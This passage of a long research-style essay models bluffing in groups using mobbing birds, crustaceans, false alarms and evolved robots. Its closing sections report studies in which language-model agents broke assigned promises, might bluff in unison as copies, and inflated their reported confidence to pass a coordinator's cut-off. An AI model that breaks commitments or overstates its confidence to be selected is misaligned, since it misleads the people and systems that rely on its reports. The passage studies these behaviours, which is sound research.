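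Larvae in the larger groups were also less likely to release fluid. Van Meyel and colleagues attribute this to larvae adjusting how much they contribute based on group size, rather than to a shortage of resources in larger groups. This supports free riding in large groups more strongly than it supports a peak in the value of bluffing at an intermediate size, because detecting a peak would require more than two group sizes.

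### Uncertain thresholds and gradual success

The mob model assumes a known, sharp threshold. If the weak bird instead thought the threshold was equally likely to be four, five, six, seven or eight, its gain from joining in the flock with eight others and *b* at 0.15 would be 4 per 1,000, compared with 16 if it knew the threshold was six. Most of this reduction comes from the possibility that the threshold is eight, because the bird would then usually be joining a mob that fails.

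Uncertainty about the threshold lowers the peak value of a bluff, but it also makes that value less sensitive to flock size. With five others, the expected loss shrinks from 25 to 18, because the threshold might be lower than six. With 15 others, the expected gain rises from 0.3 to 0.8, because the threshold might be higher than six.

The same numbers apply if success rises gradually. If *S*(*m*) is the chance that *m* birds drive the hawk away, joining reduces the weak bird's risk by the average of

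[*S*(*X* + 1) − *S*(*X*)] × *r* − [1 − *S*(*X* + 1)] × (*b* − *r*).

The first bracket is how much one more bird improves the mob's chances, and the second is the chance that the mob fails even with that bird. If four birds succeed 20% of the time, five succeed 40%, and so on up to certainty at eight, the results are the same as for the uncertain threshold. In a single encounter, it makes no difference to the weak bird whether it is unsure of a fixed threshold or the hawk's response is a matter of chance, but over many encounters it does, because a bird can learn where a fixed threshold lies.

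Large groups also may not fail more often if the chance of success rises gradually with effort. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* treats the volunteer's dilemma as a special case of a model that allows this gradual rise. In that model, adding players can raise or lower the group's chance of success, depending on how the chance rises with effort.

A weak bird benefits more from knowing how many others have joined than from any change in these assumptions. Suppose it can count the mob and joins only when five others are already there. In the flock with eight others, it then gains 25 per 1,000 at either value of *b*, because it never enters a mob that fails. Without counting, the more vulnerable bird loses 13 per 1,000. The jackdaws that Coomes and colleagues tested could at least partly count in this way, since they responded to the number of callers.

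However, the hawk may attack while a bird waits for the mob to be complete, and a bird that hears the callers may not know how many silent birds are on their way. If the mob still lacks two weak birds and each waits for the other, it will never be complete.

### Several bluffers at once

One bluffer is not enough when a flock is two or three birds short of the threshold. Suppose there are five strong birds, each of which joins with probability 0.7, and one, two or three weak birds that either all join or all hide. The threshold is still six. The table shows how many deaths per 1,000 encounters each weak bird avoids if they all join.

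| Weak birds acting together | Gain for each if *b* = 0.15 | Gain for each if *b* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −150 |
| 2 | 29 | −42 |
| 3 | 76 | 51 |

Bluffing can therefore benefit three birds that would each have lost by bluffing alone, but only if they act together. With two weak birds and *b* at 0.15, each gains 12 by joining if the other joins, and loses 25 if the other hides. The outcome is stable if both join or if both hide, much as Nöldeke and Peña's game has one stable equilibrium with contributors and one without. A flock in which no weak bird bluffs may be stuck in the worse of two stable states.

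At the higher value of *b*, the three weak birds would do well to join together, but their agreement is slightly unstable because each bird does better, by about 2 per 1,000, if it hides while the other two join. If all three reason this way, none of them joins.

The hawk also limits bluffing, because in the earlier testing example it gained from attacking once more than 25% of the displaying birds were bluffers. One bluffer in a mob of six makes up 17%, but three make up half. If the hawk can learn this, it has most reason to test the mob that benefits most from bluffers acting together. A mob of twelve could contain three bluffers without exceeding the limit, but the mob would not need them if six birds are enough to drive the hawk away.

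### Group size in other simulations

Two of the following simulations model how animals or robots act together against a predator, and the other two model deception inside a group. None of them tests the prediction that a bluff is most valuable near the threshold.

In Sanoubari's robot experiment, participation was higher in groups of ten than in groups of three, but the share of runs in which every robot joined did not differ significantly (50% with ten robots, 40% with three). Limiting the range of the calls reduced participation more in the small groups. Ten robots on the same floor are closer together than three, so a call probably reaches another robot more easily.

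The experiment therefore supports an effect of group size on recruitment, but in the opposite direction to the one the volunteer's dilemma predicts. The robots could not bluff, and they had no reason to free ride because joining had no downside and they followed a fixed rule. In two of the 60 runs, one robot drove at the lamp alone, possibly because its answer never reached the robot that had called. A weak bird that joins because it expects company could also end up alone.

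In *Modelling collective decision-making*, Watzek, Hauber and colleagues (2021) simulated prey that could detect a predator, signal about it, and either retreat or approach. In several scenarios, more prey survived when they signalled collectively than when each relied on its own detection. Signalling sometimes reduced the number of prey that detected the predator themselves, but not when those that had seen it both signalled and approached, as mobbing birds do. Watzek and colleagues concluded that such group decisions can emerge from simple rules without a leader. Their results support the value of acting together, but do not show how many bluffers a mob can use, because the prey signalled about a predator's presence rather than their own strength.

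The other two simulations concern lies that group-mates tell one another. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents talked in pairs about their own honesty, their partner's or a third agent's. Each agent tried to gain a reputation for honesty. When agents lied, they praised those who had spoken well of them and disparaged those who had not. In most settings, a liar had a 10% chance of giving itself away by "blushing".

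Liars in the reputation game can benefit from one another. Some agents seek out partners with poor reputations, because a dishonest friend will often praise them falsely to others. Enßlin and colleagues list this "deception symbiosis" among the effects that emerged. It takes at least three agents, because a liar needs an ally who will lie for it and someone else who will believe the ally. This minimum comes from the structure of gossip, not from a threshold for driving off a predator. Bluffers in a mob also help each other, but they do so by adding to the number confronting an outsider.

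Members of a small group can also expose a liar by warning each other, whereas a predator that meets a flock only once has nobody to warn it. In one run with three agents who believed each other too readily, the least honest agent told the truth only about 27% of the time but at first had a good reputation. It then admitted its dishonesty twice to the same listener, who repeatedly told the third agent, and its reputation never recovered.

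Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues (2021) examined group size directly in *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks*. In their game, a sender rolls a die and reports the result truthfully or falsely to a group of receivers, who each either believe the report or don't. A receiver's payoff depends on whether it names the right number and on how many others are misled. After each round, players tend to copy more successful neighbours. The 500 players form a ring of overlapping groups.

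When senders gained from misleading receivers and the misled receivers were harmed, almost 70% of players in groups of four became both honest and trusting. This share fell steadily as the groups grew, and was close to zero in groups of ten or more. Kumar and colleagues explain that larger groups make the ring behave more like a population in which everyone meets everyone else, where honesty and trust hardly ever evolved together. In small groups, honest players interact mainly with a few neighbours, among whom honesty can spread.

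This resembles Davis and Arkin's finding that honesty was best in smaller mobs, but the mechanism is different. In the mob, honesty is best below the threshold because a bluffer is likely to die in a failed attempt. Kumar and colleagues' game has no threshold, and a lie harms the liar's own group. Group size was also only part of the explanation. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the ring with records of real face-to-face contacts, the share of honest and trusting players was about 17% in a primary school and above 60% at a conference.

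## Evidence from animals and evolved robots

Davis and Arkin based their simulated birds on Arabian babblers, and biologists have since tested how real babblers react when a raptor appears. Biologists have studied bluffing mostly in crustaceans that fight one on one, with no group involved.

### Arabian babblers and their calls

One member of a babbler group sometimes acts as a sentinel and calls when it detects a predator. For *The function of sentinel alarm calls in the Arabian babbler* (2020), Ostreiher and Heifetz observed ten groups in natural conditions and recorded 1,000 reactions by 55 foraging birds to 268 sets of sentinel calls. Most often, the forager stopped feeding at once, flew to the nearest treetop and began calling too. The sentinel always stayed where it was and kept calling. The calls continued as long as the raptor was in sight and then died away, and the birds went back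 to feeding.

This is odd behaviour if the calls are only a warning to the flock. Amotz and Avishag Zahavi asked why babblers go on calling long after the whole flock has joined in, and why they call so loudly when a softer call would alert the others without attracting predators. Ostreiher and Heifetz inferred from the babblers' behaviour that the calls mainly serve to deter the raptor from giving chase, although the foragers also benefit from the warning. A direct test would compare how often raptors attack calling and silent birds.

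In *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?*, Heifetz, Heller and Ostreiher tested whether each bird chooses at random, independently of the others, between calling and fleeing to shelter, as the simplest solution to the volunteer's dilemma requires. In natural conditions, the birds' reactions were not independent. When the researchers broadcast recorded alarm calls instead, they could not rule out independence, but this does not show that the birds choose at random. The difference may arise because a real raptor gives every bird the same additional information, such as how close it is.

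The result matters for the mob model in the previous section, which assumed that birds join independently. When a failed mob was only slightly more dangerous than hiding, a weak bird in a flock with eight others, each joining 70% of the time, gained 16 per 1,000 encounters by joining. Suppose instead that all eight are bold in half of the encounters, each joining 90% of the time, and timid in the other half, each joining 50% of the time. Participation still averages 70%, but the weak bird now loses 3 per 1,000 by joining, because the others are less often exactly one bird short and more often too few for it to make a difference.

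### The watchful babbler model

If calling deters raptors, a babbler might be expected to call all the time in case one is near. The Zahavis' answer was that a bird calling from a treetop exposes itself to raptors it hasn't noticed. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2001), in *Alarm calls as costly signals of antipredator vigilance*, turned the idea into a game between one babbler and one predator:

1. A predator is nearby with some probability, and the bird sees something that makes this seem more or less likely.
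2. The bird calls or stays silent. Calling costs it *c*, the risk of attracting a second predator.
3. The predator, if there is one, chases the bird or leaves. A chase costs the predator *d*, and a capture is worth 1.

If predators chase only silent birds, a bird should call when its risk of being caught if it stays silent is more than *c*. That risk is the chance that a predator is there multiplied by the chance that a chase would succeed. In the invented figures below, *c* is 0.10.

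| What the bird has seen | Chance that a hawk is there | Chance of capture if chased | Risk if silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passing shadow | 10% | 50% | 5% | Silence |
| A hawk, clearly | 90% | 20% | 18% | Calling |
| A hawk, clearly and very early | 99% | 5% | 5% | Silence |

If a chase takes 0.3 off the hawk's payoff, the hawk still gains 0.2 on average by chasing a bird that has seen only a shadow, but loses 0.1 by chasing one that has seen it clearly. As long as very early sightings are rare, the hawk does best to chase silent birds and leave callers alone.

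For calls to be honest in this way, the birds that think they are in most danger must also be harder to catch, which Bergstrom and Lachmann admit sounds contradictory. Both can be true of a bird with a clear view, because it is worried when it is almost sure that a hawk is there, and the same knowledge helps it escape.

Calling has to handicap the caller in this game, because otherwise every bird would call constantly and hawks would stop listening. But the model gives every bird the same handicap. In the Zahavis' argument, a bird that has not seen the raptor takes a greater risk by calling than one that has, and such a difference could keep calls honest even if calling did not handicap informed birds.

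Honest calls can also leave the birds worse off. Suppose hawks meet equal numbers of birds that have seen only a shadow and birds that have seen the hawk clearly, so that a chase succeeds 35% of the time on average. If each chase meant giving up the equivalent of 0.4 of a catch, hawks would leave every bird alone if none of them called. Once the birds that saw the hawk clearly call, hawks can tell that the silent ones are easy to catch, and start to chase them. Bergstrom and Lachmann suggest that prey could become trapped in this state if, for example, calling evolved when hawks gave up little by chasing and other food later became more abundant.

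The model predicts more calling where predators are common, and less demanding signals where chases are demanding. It also predicts that in some species a bird that sees the predator very early will slip away in silence, as in the last row of the table. We would not expect this from a bird that calls to warn its relatives. Ostreiher and Heifetz's sentinels always stayed and called, but this is not evidence against the prediction, because their observations began with an alarm call and so would have missed any sentinel that slipped away without calling.

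Bergstrom and Lachmann's model does not include group size, because they left flocks for later work. Its signal also indicates that the caller has noticed the predator, not that the caller is strong. A slow babbler that calls after seeing a hawk is therefore honest in this model, and a bluffer would be a bird that calls without having seen anything. None of this research on babblers shows an unfit bird bluffing in a mob. To show that, a researcher would have to measure the condition of the birds that call and those that hide, and then show that the raptor responds to how strong the callers seem.

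### Mantis shrimps that cannot fight

Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that fight with powerful forelimbs. They shed their shells as they grow, and a newly moulted animal is too soft to fight. Adams and Caldwell observed that such animals still threaten their rivals. *Building a dishonest signal* lists these bluffs, which Steger and Caldwell reported in 1983, among the known cases of unreliable signalling. The weakness is temporary, so the same animal can threaten honestly for most of its life and bluff after each moult.

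Mantis shrimps have some honest information about their rivals. According to *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations*, they assess coloured spots on each other's limbs during contests, and animals with darker spots have more powerful weapons. Diet may link spot colour to weapon power. If so, the colour probably reflects how well an animal has fed over a long period, and a rival could not tell from it that the animal had just moulted.

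Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons modelled such threats in 1995. In their game, as Hurd describes it in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997), one animal chooses between two signals and the other between two replies. Threatening makes the signaller more vulnerable if its rival attacks, so the cost of a threat depends on the signaller's strength and the reply. Bluffing can be stable in this model. The strongest and weakest animals threaten, while those of intermediate strength do not.

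A simplified example with invented numbers shows why residents of intermediate strength do not threaten. A resident defends a burrow worth 10 against intruders whose strength is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The stronger animal wins any fight, and fighting reduces the resident's total by 1. Without a threat, every intruder attacks. A threat drives away intruders weaker than 60, but a resident that threatens and then loses suffers an injury equivalent to losing 12.

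| Resident's strength | Average payoff without a threat | Average payoff with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 98 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

The weakest resident gains from threatening because most of the intruders it scares off would have beaten it. A resident of strength 50 would have beaten most of them anyway, so it risks injury for little benefit. The strongest resident also gains little from the threat, but it hardly ever loses a fight and so risks almost nothing. In this example, residents do better to threaten if their strength is below 18 or above 95. The example fixes the intruders' behaviour in advance, whereas in a stable state the intruders must also respond as well as they can.

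Hurd objects that a game with one signaller cannot be extended to contests in which both animals display. He analysed a version of Enquist's model, in which two rivals signal at the same time, and added a cost to one of the displays. When the cost was large enough to matter, weak animals used the costly display and strong animals used the free one, the opposite of what the handicap principle predicts. Strong animals can win by force, so they gain less by avoiding a fight and are less willing to use a costly signal that might prevent it. His objection applies less to mobbing, because the hawk does not display back, although a mob has many signallers and the game has only one.

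### Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

A male fiddler crab has one enlarged claw, which can account for 40% of his body mass. He fights other males with it and waves it at females. If he loses it, he grows another that is about as long but lighter and more slender. In *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000) wrote that they believed the regrown claw was the first example of a dishonest signal that males commonly use both to attract mates and to fight rivals.

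Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured how hard crabs of the Australian species *Uca mjoebergi* pinched a force sensor and how well they resisted being pulled out of artificial burrows. Regrown claws closed with less force than original ones, but crabs with either kind resisted pulling equally well. Among males with original claws, those with longer claws pinched harder and held on more firmly, even after allowing for body size, but claw length did not reliably predict either measure among males with regrown claws.

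Rivals cannot tell regrown claws from original ones by sight. Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, found that 20 of 269 males in the same population (7.4%) had regrown claws. Over half an hour, wandering males challenged 28 of 77 residents with regrown claws and 27 of 86 with original claws, so they did not single out the weaker fighters.

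The bluff works less well when a male has to defend a burrow. Residents won 92 of 98 fights when both males had original claws, but residents with regrown claws won only 24 of 34. As intruders, males with regrown claws did no worse than others. Lailvaux and colleagues explain that an intruder can choose whom to challenge, but a resident must face every challenger or lose his burrow. Reaney and colleagues also watched 27 pairs of neighbours matched for size, and in 20 pairs the male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first.

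Males with regrown claws partly make up for this by avoiding fights. Reaney and colleagues moved 44 males with original claws and 44 with regrown claws away from their burrows and followed them until they found new ones. Thirty of the males with original claws evicted another male, while 26 of those with regrown claws evicted a female or took an empty burrow. Both groups took about the same time to find a new burrow.

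Females approached males with regrown claws more often than other males, but none of the 33 males the researchers saw mating had a regrown claw. Reaney and colleagues suggest that males with regrown claws end up with poorer burrows, which females inspect before choosing a mate. But the evidence for a mating penalty is weak. If these males mated in proportion to their numbers, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none among 33 mating males.

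Bluffers were more common among the fighters that Muramatsu and Koga filmed on a Japanese mudflat for *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*. Of 139 *Uca lactea* males, 29 (21%) had regrown claws. These males beat males with original claws in 41.7% of cases, but this figure overstates their fighting ability because they tended to fight smaller opponents. The study also counted only contests with physical contact, so it missed the most successful bluffs, which prevent contact altogether.

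Muramatsu and Koga also describe how the other males respond. Fights usually start with contact, then the crabs interlock claws, and then one flings the other. The risk of injury is low until the claws interlock. Males with regrown claws act aggressively at first but give up if the fight escalates. They favour opponents whose large claw is on the opposite side, probably because two such claws are harder to lock together. Males with original claws favour opponents whose large claw is on the same side, and often persist against rivals with longer claws. They beat males with longer, regrown claws in 42.9% of cases. One evicted a resident whose claw was 42.7% longer than his.

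Persisting against a larger rival is a form of testing, and crabs can begin it with little risk in the contact stage. In the testing calculation for hawks and mobs, receivers should test more as bluffers become more common. Males seem to call bluffs more readily in the Japanese population, where bluffers made up a larger share, but the comparison involves different species, and one percentage is of males in the population while the other is of males that fought. Stronger evidence would come from changing the number of regrown claws on a single mudflat and measuring whether rivals persist longer.

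The share of bluffers in these populations also arises differently than in a hybrid equilibrium. It depends on how many males lose a claw to predators, fights and difficult moults. Reaney and colleagues describe growing a weaker replacement as making "the best of a bad job". A male cannot choose whether his long claw is weak or strong, only when to display it and whom to fight. This resembles the case in which weak birds are so rare that all of them can bluff, except that male crabs keep testing each other.

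In *Biomimetic robots reveal flexible adjustment of sexual signalling in a wild invertebrate*, wild male fiddler crabs shared their mudflat with a robot that waved a large or small claw. The males were more likely to stay above ground when the robot waved, especially if its claw was small. This supports the idea that males judge rivals partly by claw size, which is why a long but weak claw can mislead them.

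### False alarms

Fork-tailed drongos steal food from both meerkats and pied babblers by giving false alarms. Pied babblers, southern African relatives of the Arabian babbler, search the sand for insects and other invertebrates. A babbler with its head down cannot watch well for predators, so it relies on alarm calls from others, including the drongo, to warn it of raptors, mongooses and snakes. If the drongo gives false alarms too often, babblers respond less strongly.

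Some alarms are true, and stopping to check could be fatal, which helps explain why babblers respond to them. If ignoring a real alarm is 50 times as harmful to a babbler as fleeing from a false one, fleeing is worthwhile even when 97% of alarms are false.

Receivers can also check a signal against other evidence. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* describes an experiment in which Western Australian magpies heard eight alarm calls in sequence. With no snake present, the birds spent 59.4% of their time vigilant after the first call and only 9.1% after the eighth. With a snake present, vigilance fell from 71.6% to 56.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The decline therefore depended on whether anything confirmed the alarm, not just on repetition of the call. A hawk cannot check a mob's strength as safely as a magpie can look for a snake.

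Some monkeys appear to deceive members of their own group with false alarm calls. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that false alarms became more frequent when competition for food was high, and that females gave them more often than others did. The monkeys were also most likely to respond to alarms when competition was high, even though alarms were least trustworthy then, and the study found too little evidence to conclude that listeners counter the deception. The paper acknowledges that the call might instead be a general alert or a sign of distress. Without playback experiments, it is hard to be sure that these calls are false alarms.

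The same problem arises with tufted capuchin monkeys. For *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, researchers recorded false alarms almost entirely at platforms they had baited with bananas to make the monkeys compete. This was a good way to get recordings, but it can't show how often capuchins give false alarms when nobody is feeding them.

The drongo and the monkeys deceive the animals they feed alongside, which a weak bird in a mob does not do. Evidence that false alarms persist therefore does not show that a flock would tolerate or benefit from weak mobbers.

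### Robots that evolved to conceal food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied a conflict within groups of ten simulated robots. Each group moved about an arena three metres square that contained a food source and a poison source. Both sources emitted red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by the colour of the floor beside them. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also, without penalty, emit blue light that other robots could see.

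Mitri and colleagues evolved 20 populations of robots for 500 generations each. Each population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups. After each generation, the program selected the best 20% of the whole population, recombined and mutated their genes, and assigned their offspring to new groups at random. The robots in a group were therefore unrelated competitors.

In one experiment, each of ten robots emitted blue light at random, half of the time. As robots found the food and stayed there, the light became brightest around it, revealing its location. The robots evolved to move towards blue light, which harmed those already feeding, because only eight could fit around the food at once and latecomers sometimes pushed them away.

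In the second experiment, the use of the light could evolve too. Mitri and colleagues measured how well it revealed the food on a scale from 0 to 1. Each robot's view was divided into quarters, ranked by how much blue light came from each, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ were the shares of time that the food lay in each ranked quarter. The measure was

*I* = 1 + (Σ *p* ln *p*) / ln 4,

which is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. That is roughly what one would get if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The robots then evolved to emit less light near the food, and the information fell sharply over the next 30 generations.

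Robots never stopped lighting up near the food entirely, because the pressure to hide it weakened as more of them did so. Robots follow blue light when it is a good guide to food, so a robot that lights up while feeding is soon joined by others. Once most feeding robots stay dark, few robots follow the light and lighting up does little harm, so mutations that switch it on persist. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% emitted it more than half of the time.

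Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by reducing its rate 100-fold from generation 250 onwards. Robots then emitted light 8% of the time near the food instead of 12%. But the information conveyed by the light did not fall, because these robots were better at finding food and more of them gathered there.

Going dark differs from bluffing because a robot that conceals food withholds information without giving the others false information. A bluffing bird has to produce a signal that the receiver responds to, whereas a robot that goes dark succeeds when no other robot responds. The robots did become much less likely to light up near food than near poison, which could mislead a robot that followed the light, but overall the light still pointed towards food. In either case, the robots competed with members of their own group over food, and no robot had any strength to exaggerate.

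The study also kept every group at ten, so it could not show how group size affects concealment. Eight robots fitted around the food, so a group of eight might have had much less reason to hide it. *Using robots to understand social behaviour* (Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues, 2013) describes another swarm, made up of real robots, that collected objects less efficiently in larger groups because the robots got in each other's way. The paper also reports that the behaviour evolved in the 2009 simulations worked on real robots. Evolving it on real robots would have taken almost two years per version of the experiment, compared with less than a week on 40 computers.

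### Observed behaviour and untested predictions

The cases differ in what the signal misrepresents and whom it misleads, which limits how much any of them can show about a mob.

| Case | What is false or hidden | How common | Who is misled | What checking risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis shrimps | Ability to fight | After a moult | A rival | Injury in a fight |
| Fiddler crabs | Strength of the claw | 7.4% of males in one population, 21% of fighters in another | A rival | Little at first contact, injury later |
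| Drongos | Presence of a predator | Some of their alarms | Foragers of another species | Death if the alarm is true |
| Evolved robots | Location of food | 61.5% never lit up near it | Group-mates | Time spent searching |

The crabs provide the best evidence that bluffers can persist as a minority and that receivers keep responding to a signal that is sometimes false. They also show that receivers test signals. The magpies show that a response can collapse when nothing confirms the signal. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show a population settling at the mixture that a hybrid equilibrium predicts, or circling around it. Showing that would require measuring signallers and receivers over many generations. The robots' stable mixture has a different cause, since mutation kept producing behaviour that selection had become too weak to remove.

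The effect of a threshold on bluffing has so far been shown only in models. Crabs and mantis shrimps fight in pairs, so a bluffer cannot be the decisive member of a group. The pine sawfly larvae described earlier are a closer match, but every larva in a depleted group was short of fluid, whereas the prediction concerns a few weak members among strong ones. To test this, an experiment on mobbing would need to vary the number of strong birds, add weak ones, and record when the predator leaves and which birds it catches.

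## What the models imply for groups of artificial agents

A designer applying the biology of bluffing to machines has to check four conditions. The group must need a minimum number of participants to succeed. Its members must differ in ability in ways the receiver cannot see. The receiver must be able to test signals, because otherwise it can only believe or ignore them. Payoffs must shape behaviour, so that agents that lose by bluffing come to bluff less.

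### Robots and language-model agents

A team of guard robots could meet the first three conditions. An intruder might leave when six robots confront it but not when five do. A robot with a nearly flat battery looks the same as a charged one, and the intruder can find out which it faces by attacking. But the threshold depends on the intruder, and one that knows how little harm the robots can do may stay however many confront it.

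Most robots do not meet the fourth condition. Sanoubari's robots drove at the lamp because they were programmed to, and they would have kept doing so no matter how many of them it destroyed. Payoffs affect robots' behavior only if a designer changes the program after seeing the results, or if the robots' behavior evolves artificially, as in Mitri and colleagues' experiments.

A very vulnerable bird may have no reason of its own to join a mob, even when its bluff would save more lives than it risks. Someone who owns a team of robots and values them equally would program a weak one to bluff in such a case. If the robots belong to different owners, the conflict between individual and group interests returns.

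A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as GPT-5 chooses actions as well as words. Groups of these agents often have thresholds, for example when a coordinator forwards only the two most promising of six answers. Agents differ in how well they handle a particular question, and a coordinator can test them by checking their answers.

It is less clear that payoffs shape the behaviour of artificial agents. A language model acquires its habits in training and usually learns the payoffs of a particular game only from its instructions. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) contrasts such models with agents that Condorelli and Furlan trained inside a game. Those agents' messages tended to become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverged. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that one model was perfectly truthful in an auction designed to reward truthful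 bids, while another, Llama-3.1-8b-instant, hardly ever bid exactly what the item was worth to it. An equilibrium calculation may therefore describe one model well and another badly. The auctions could still look equally efficient, so a good outcome does not show that the agents were honest.

### Promises that language models break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep public promises that they can privately break. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six well-known games. In each scenario, they assigned the model a promise, told it what the other players had promised, and asked what it would do. The other players existed only as these promises. Each model answered every scenario five times, and its most common answer counted as its decision.

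The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that ignored its own promises would have broken 67% of them. Three of the games have two options and three have six, and the scenarios assign each option as the promise equally often, so such an agent would break half of its promises in the first three games and five sixths in the others. GPT-5-mini's rate, 66.7%, was about the same as this baseline. The average model gave its promise some weight, but not much. The instructions told the models to maximise their own payout, so the experiment measures how far a promise restrains an agent that has a selfish goal.

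Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises into four classes by their effects on the agent and on the group, assuming that the other players kept their word. The last column of the table shows how often models broke a promise in each way when the game allowed it.

| Class | Agent's own payoff | Group's outcome | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Improves or stays the same | Catching one fish instead of the promised two, which keeps a shared lake from collapsing | 72.9% |
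| Selfish | Rises | Worsens | Ordering an expensive dish after promising a cheap one, when everyone splits the bill | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Improves | Catching no fish, so that the lake survives for the others | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Worsens or stays the same | Going to a bar after promising to stay at home, and making it too crowded to enjoy | 19.3% |

The volunteer's dilemma shows why the term "win-win" can mislead. In this version, a volunteer gets 0, while a player that refuses gets 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. Suppose an agent has promised to refuse and nobody else has promised to volunteer. If the others do refuse, the agent is decisive, and breaking its promise by volunteering raises its own payoff from −5 to 0 and everyone else's from −5 to 1.

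Suppose the agent and one other player have both promised to volunteer. If the agent withdraws, it gets 1 instead of 0, and the group is no worse off because the other player still volunteers. Shi and colleagues also count this as win-win, although it doesn't benefit the group. If the other player reasons the same way, both withdraw and everyone gets −5.

In a group of *n*, an agent can profit by breaking its promise in *n* combinations of promises, and only one of them is a rescue. Rescues therefore make up a third of these opportunities in a group of three and a tenth in a group of ten. If a large group has a high rate of win-win lies, most of those lies are agents withdrawing when another agent has promised to do the job.

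The overall rate of promise-breaking changed by about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five. Shi and colleagues extended the three two-option games to groups of ten and again found no systematic trend. In the volunteer's dilemma, the average rate stayed between 35% and 41%, but some models varied more. Qwen3-235B broke none of its promises in groups of three, 25% in groups of six and 5% in groups of ten.

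The design was unlikely to show the effect of group size that the volunteer's dilemma predicts. That effect arises because players do not know who else will volunteer, but these models had a list of promises. An agent that believes the list has one best choice in each situation, and its assigned promise matches that choice half of the time. So it will break exactly half of its promises in a group of any size, as GPT-5-mini did in the volunteer's dilemma at every size from three to ten.

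The comparison with a weak bird is limited in other ways. The models did not choose their promises, so the experiment tests whether they keep a commitment, not whether they would make a false one to gain an advantage. Unlike a bluff about strength, a promise concerns what an agent will do rather than what it can do, and every player in these games had the same abilities. No receiver acted on the promise or tested it. Each game was played once, so breaking a promise could not harm an agent's reputation.

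Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In 83% of GPT-5-mini's cases the reasoning did not mention the promise, compared with 19% of Qwen3-235B's. Bond and Robinson's definition of deception, which requires no intention, suits such agents better than one based on a plan to mislead. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its choice. In one published example, the reasoning favors keeping a promise to catch no fish, yet the recorded choice is to catch five. This may be because the recorded choice was the most common of five answers, while the reasoning came from only one.

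### Copies that may all bluff together

A mixture of bluffers and honest individuals can be stable only if weak individuals behave differently from one another or each varies its behaviour independently of the others, and copies of one program may do neither. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software agents are easy to duplicate and lists correlated failures among similar agents as a risk.

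Suppose a team of six strong robots and four weak ones faces an opponent with the same payoffs as the earlier hawk, which gains by attacking when more than 25% of the animals displaying strength are bluffers. If two weak robots bluff, the share is 25%, so attacking does not yet pay. But if all four weak robots run the same program on the same information, either all of them bluff or none does. If all four bluff, the share rises to 40% and an attack is worth 1.2 to the opponent on average. An opponent that knows the team's make-up and can count will therefore attack when it sees ten robots displaying strength and leave when it sees six, so the bluff causes the attack it was meant to prevent. If each weak robot decided by its own coin toss, all four would make the same choice only one time in eight.

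The idea that language-model agents would bluff in unison is an inference, because the relevant experiments did not involve claims about strength. Shi and colleagues' repeated trials give it some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of scenarios, so five copies in the same situation would usually have kept or broken the promise together. Qwen3-30B gave the same answer all five times in only 22%. Copies in a real team would also have seen different things, which should make them act less alike.

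Evidence from other games is mixed. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of copies tended to do well when they had to choose the same action and badly when they had to choose different ones, because knowing that they were identical gave them no way to decide which should do what. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, most models were better at choosing differently when told that the other player was a copy than when told only that it was another language model, although their choices were not fully random when they were instructed to choose at random.

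Random numbers from outside the model would solve much of the problem. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which several identical players each generate a random string and take roles according to the order of the strings. The four weak robots could each draw a number and let only the two lowest bluff. Exactly two would then bluff every time, compared with 37.5% of the time if each tossed a coin, so a designer can control the share of bluffers more precisely than natural selection can. But the weak robots would first have to identify themselves to each other, and an opponent that intercepted those messages would learn which robots to attack.

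### Overstating ability near a cut-off

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied something closer to a bluff about strength. Six language-model agents each contributed material in response to a web query, and a coordinator selected the two agents that reported the most confidence. The researchers held each agent's contribution and initial confidence fixed, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs, so that only the report could change.

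When selection brought a reward, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. Adding a score that rewarded accurate reports reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off.

The score failed because its penalty is smallest where the temptation is greatest. If an agent overstates its confidence by *d*, it loses an average of *ηd*², where *η* is the weight of the score. If selection is worth *b*, overstating is profitable whenever the agent can reach the cut-off with a *d* for which

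*b* > *ηd*².

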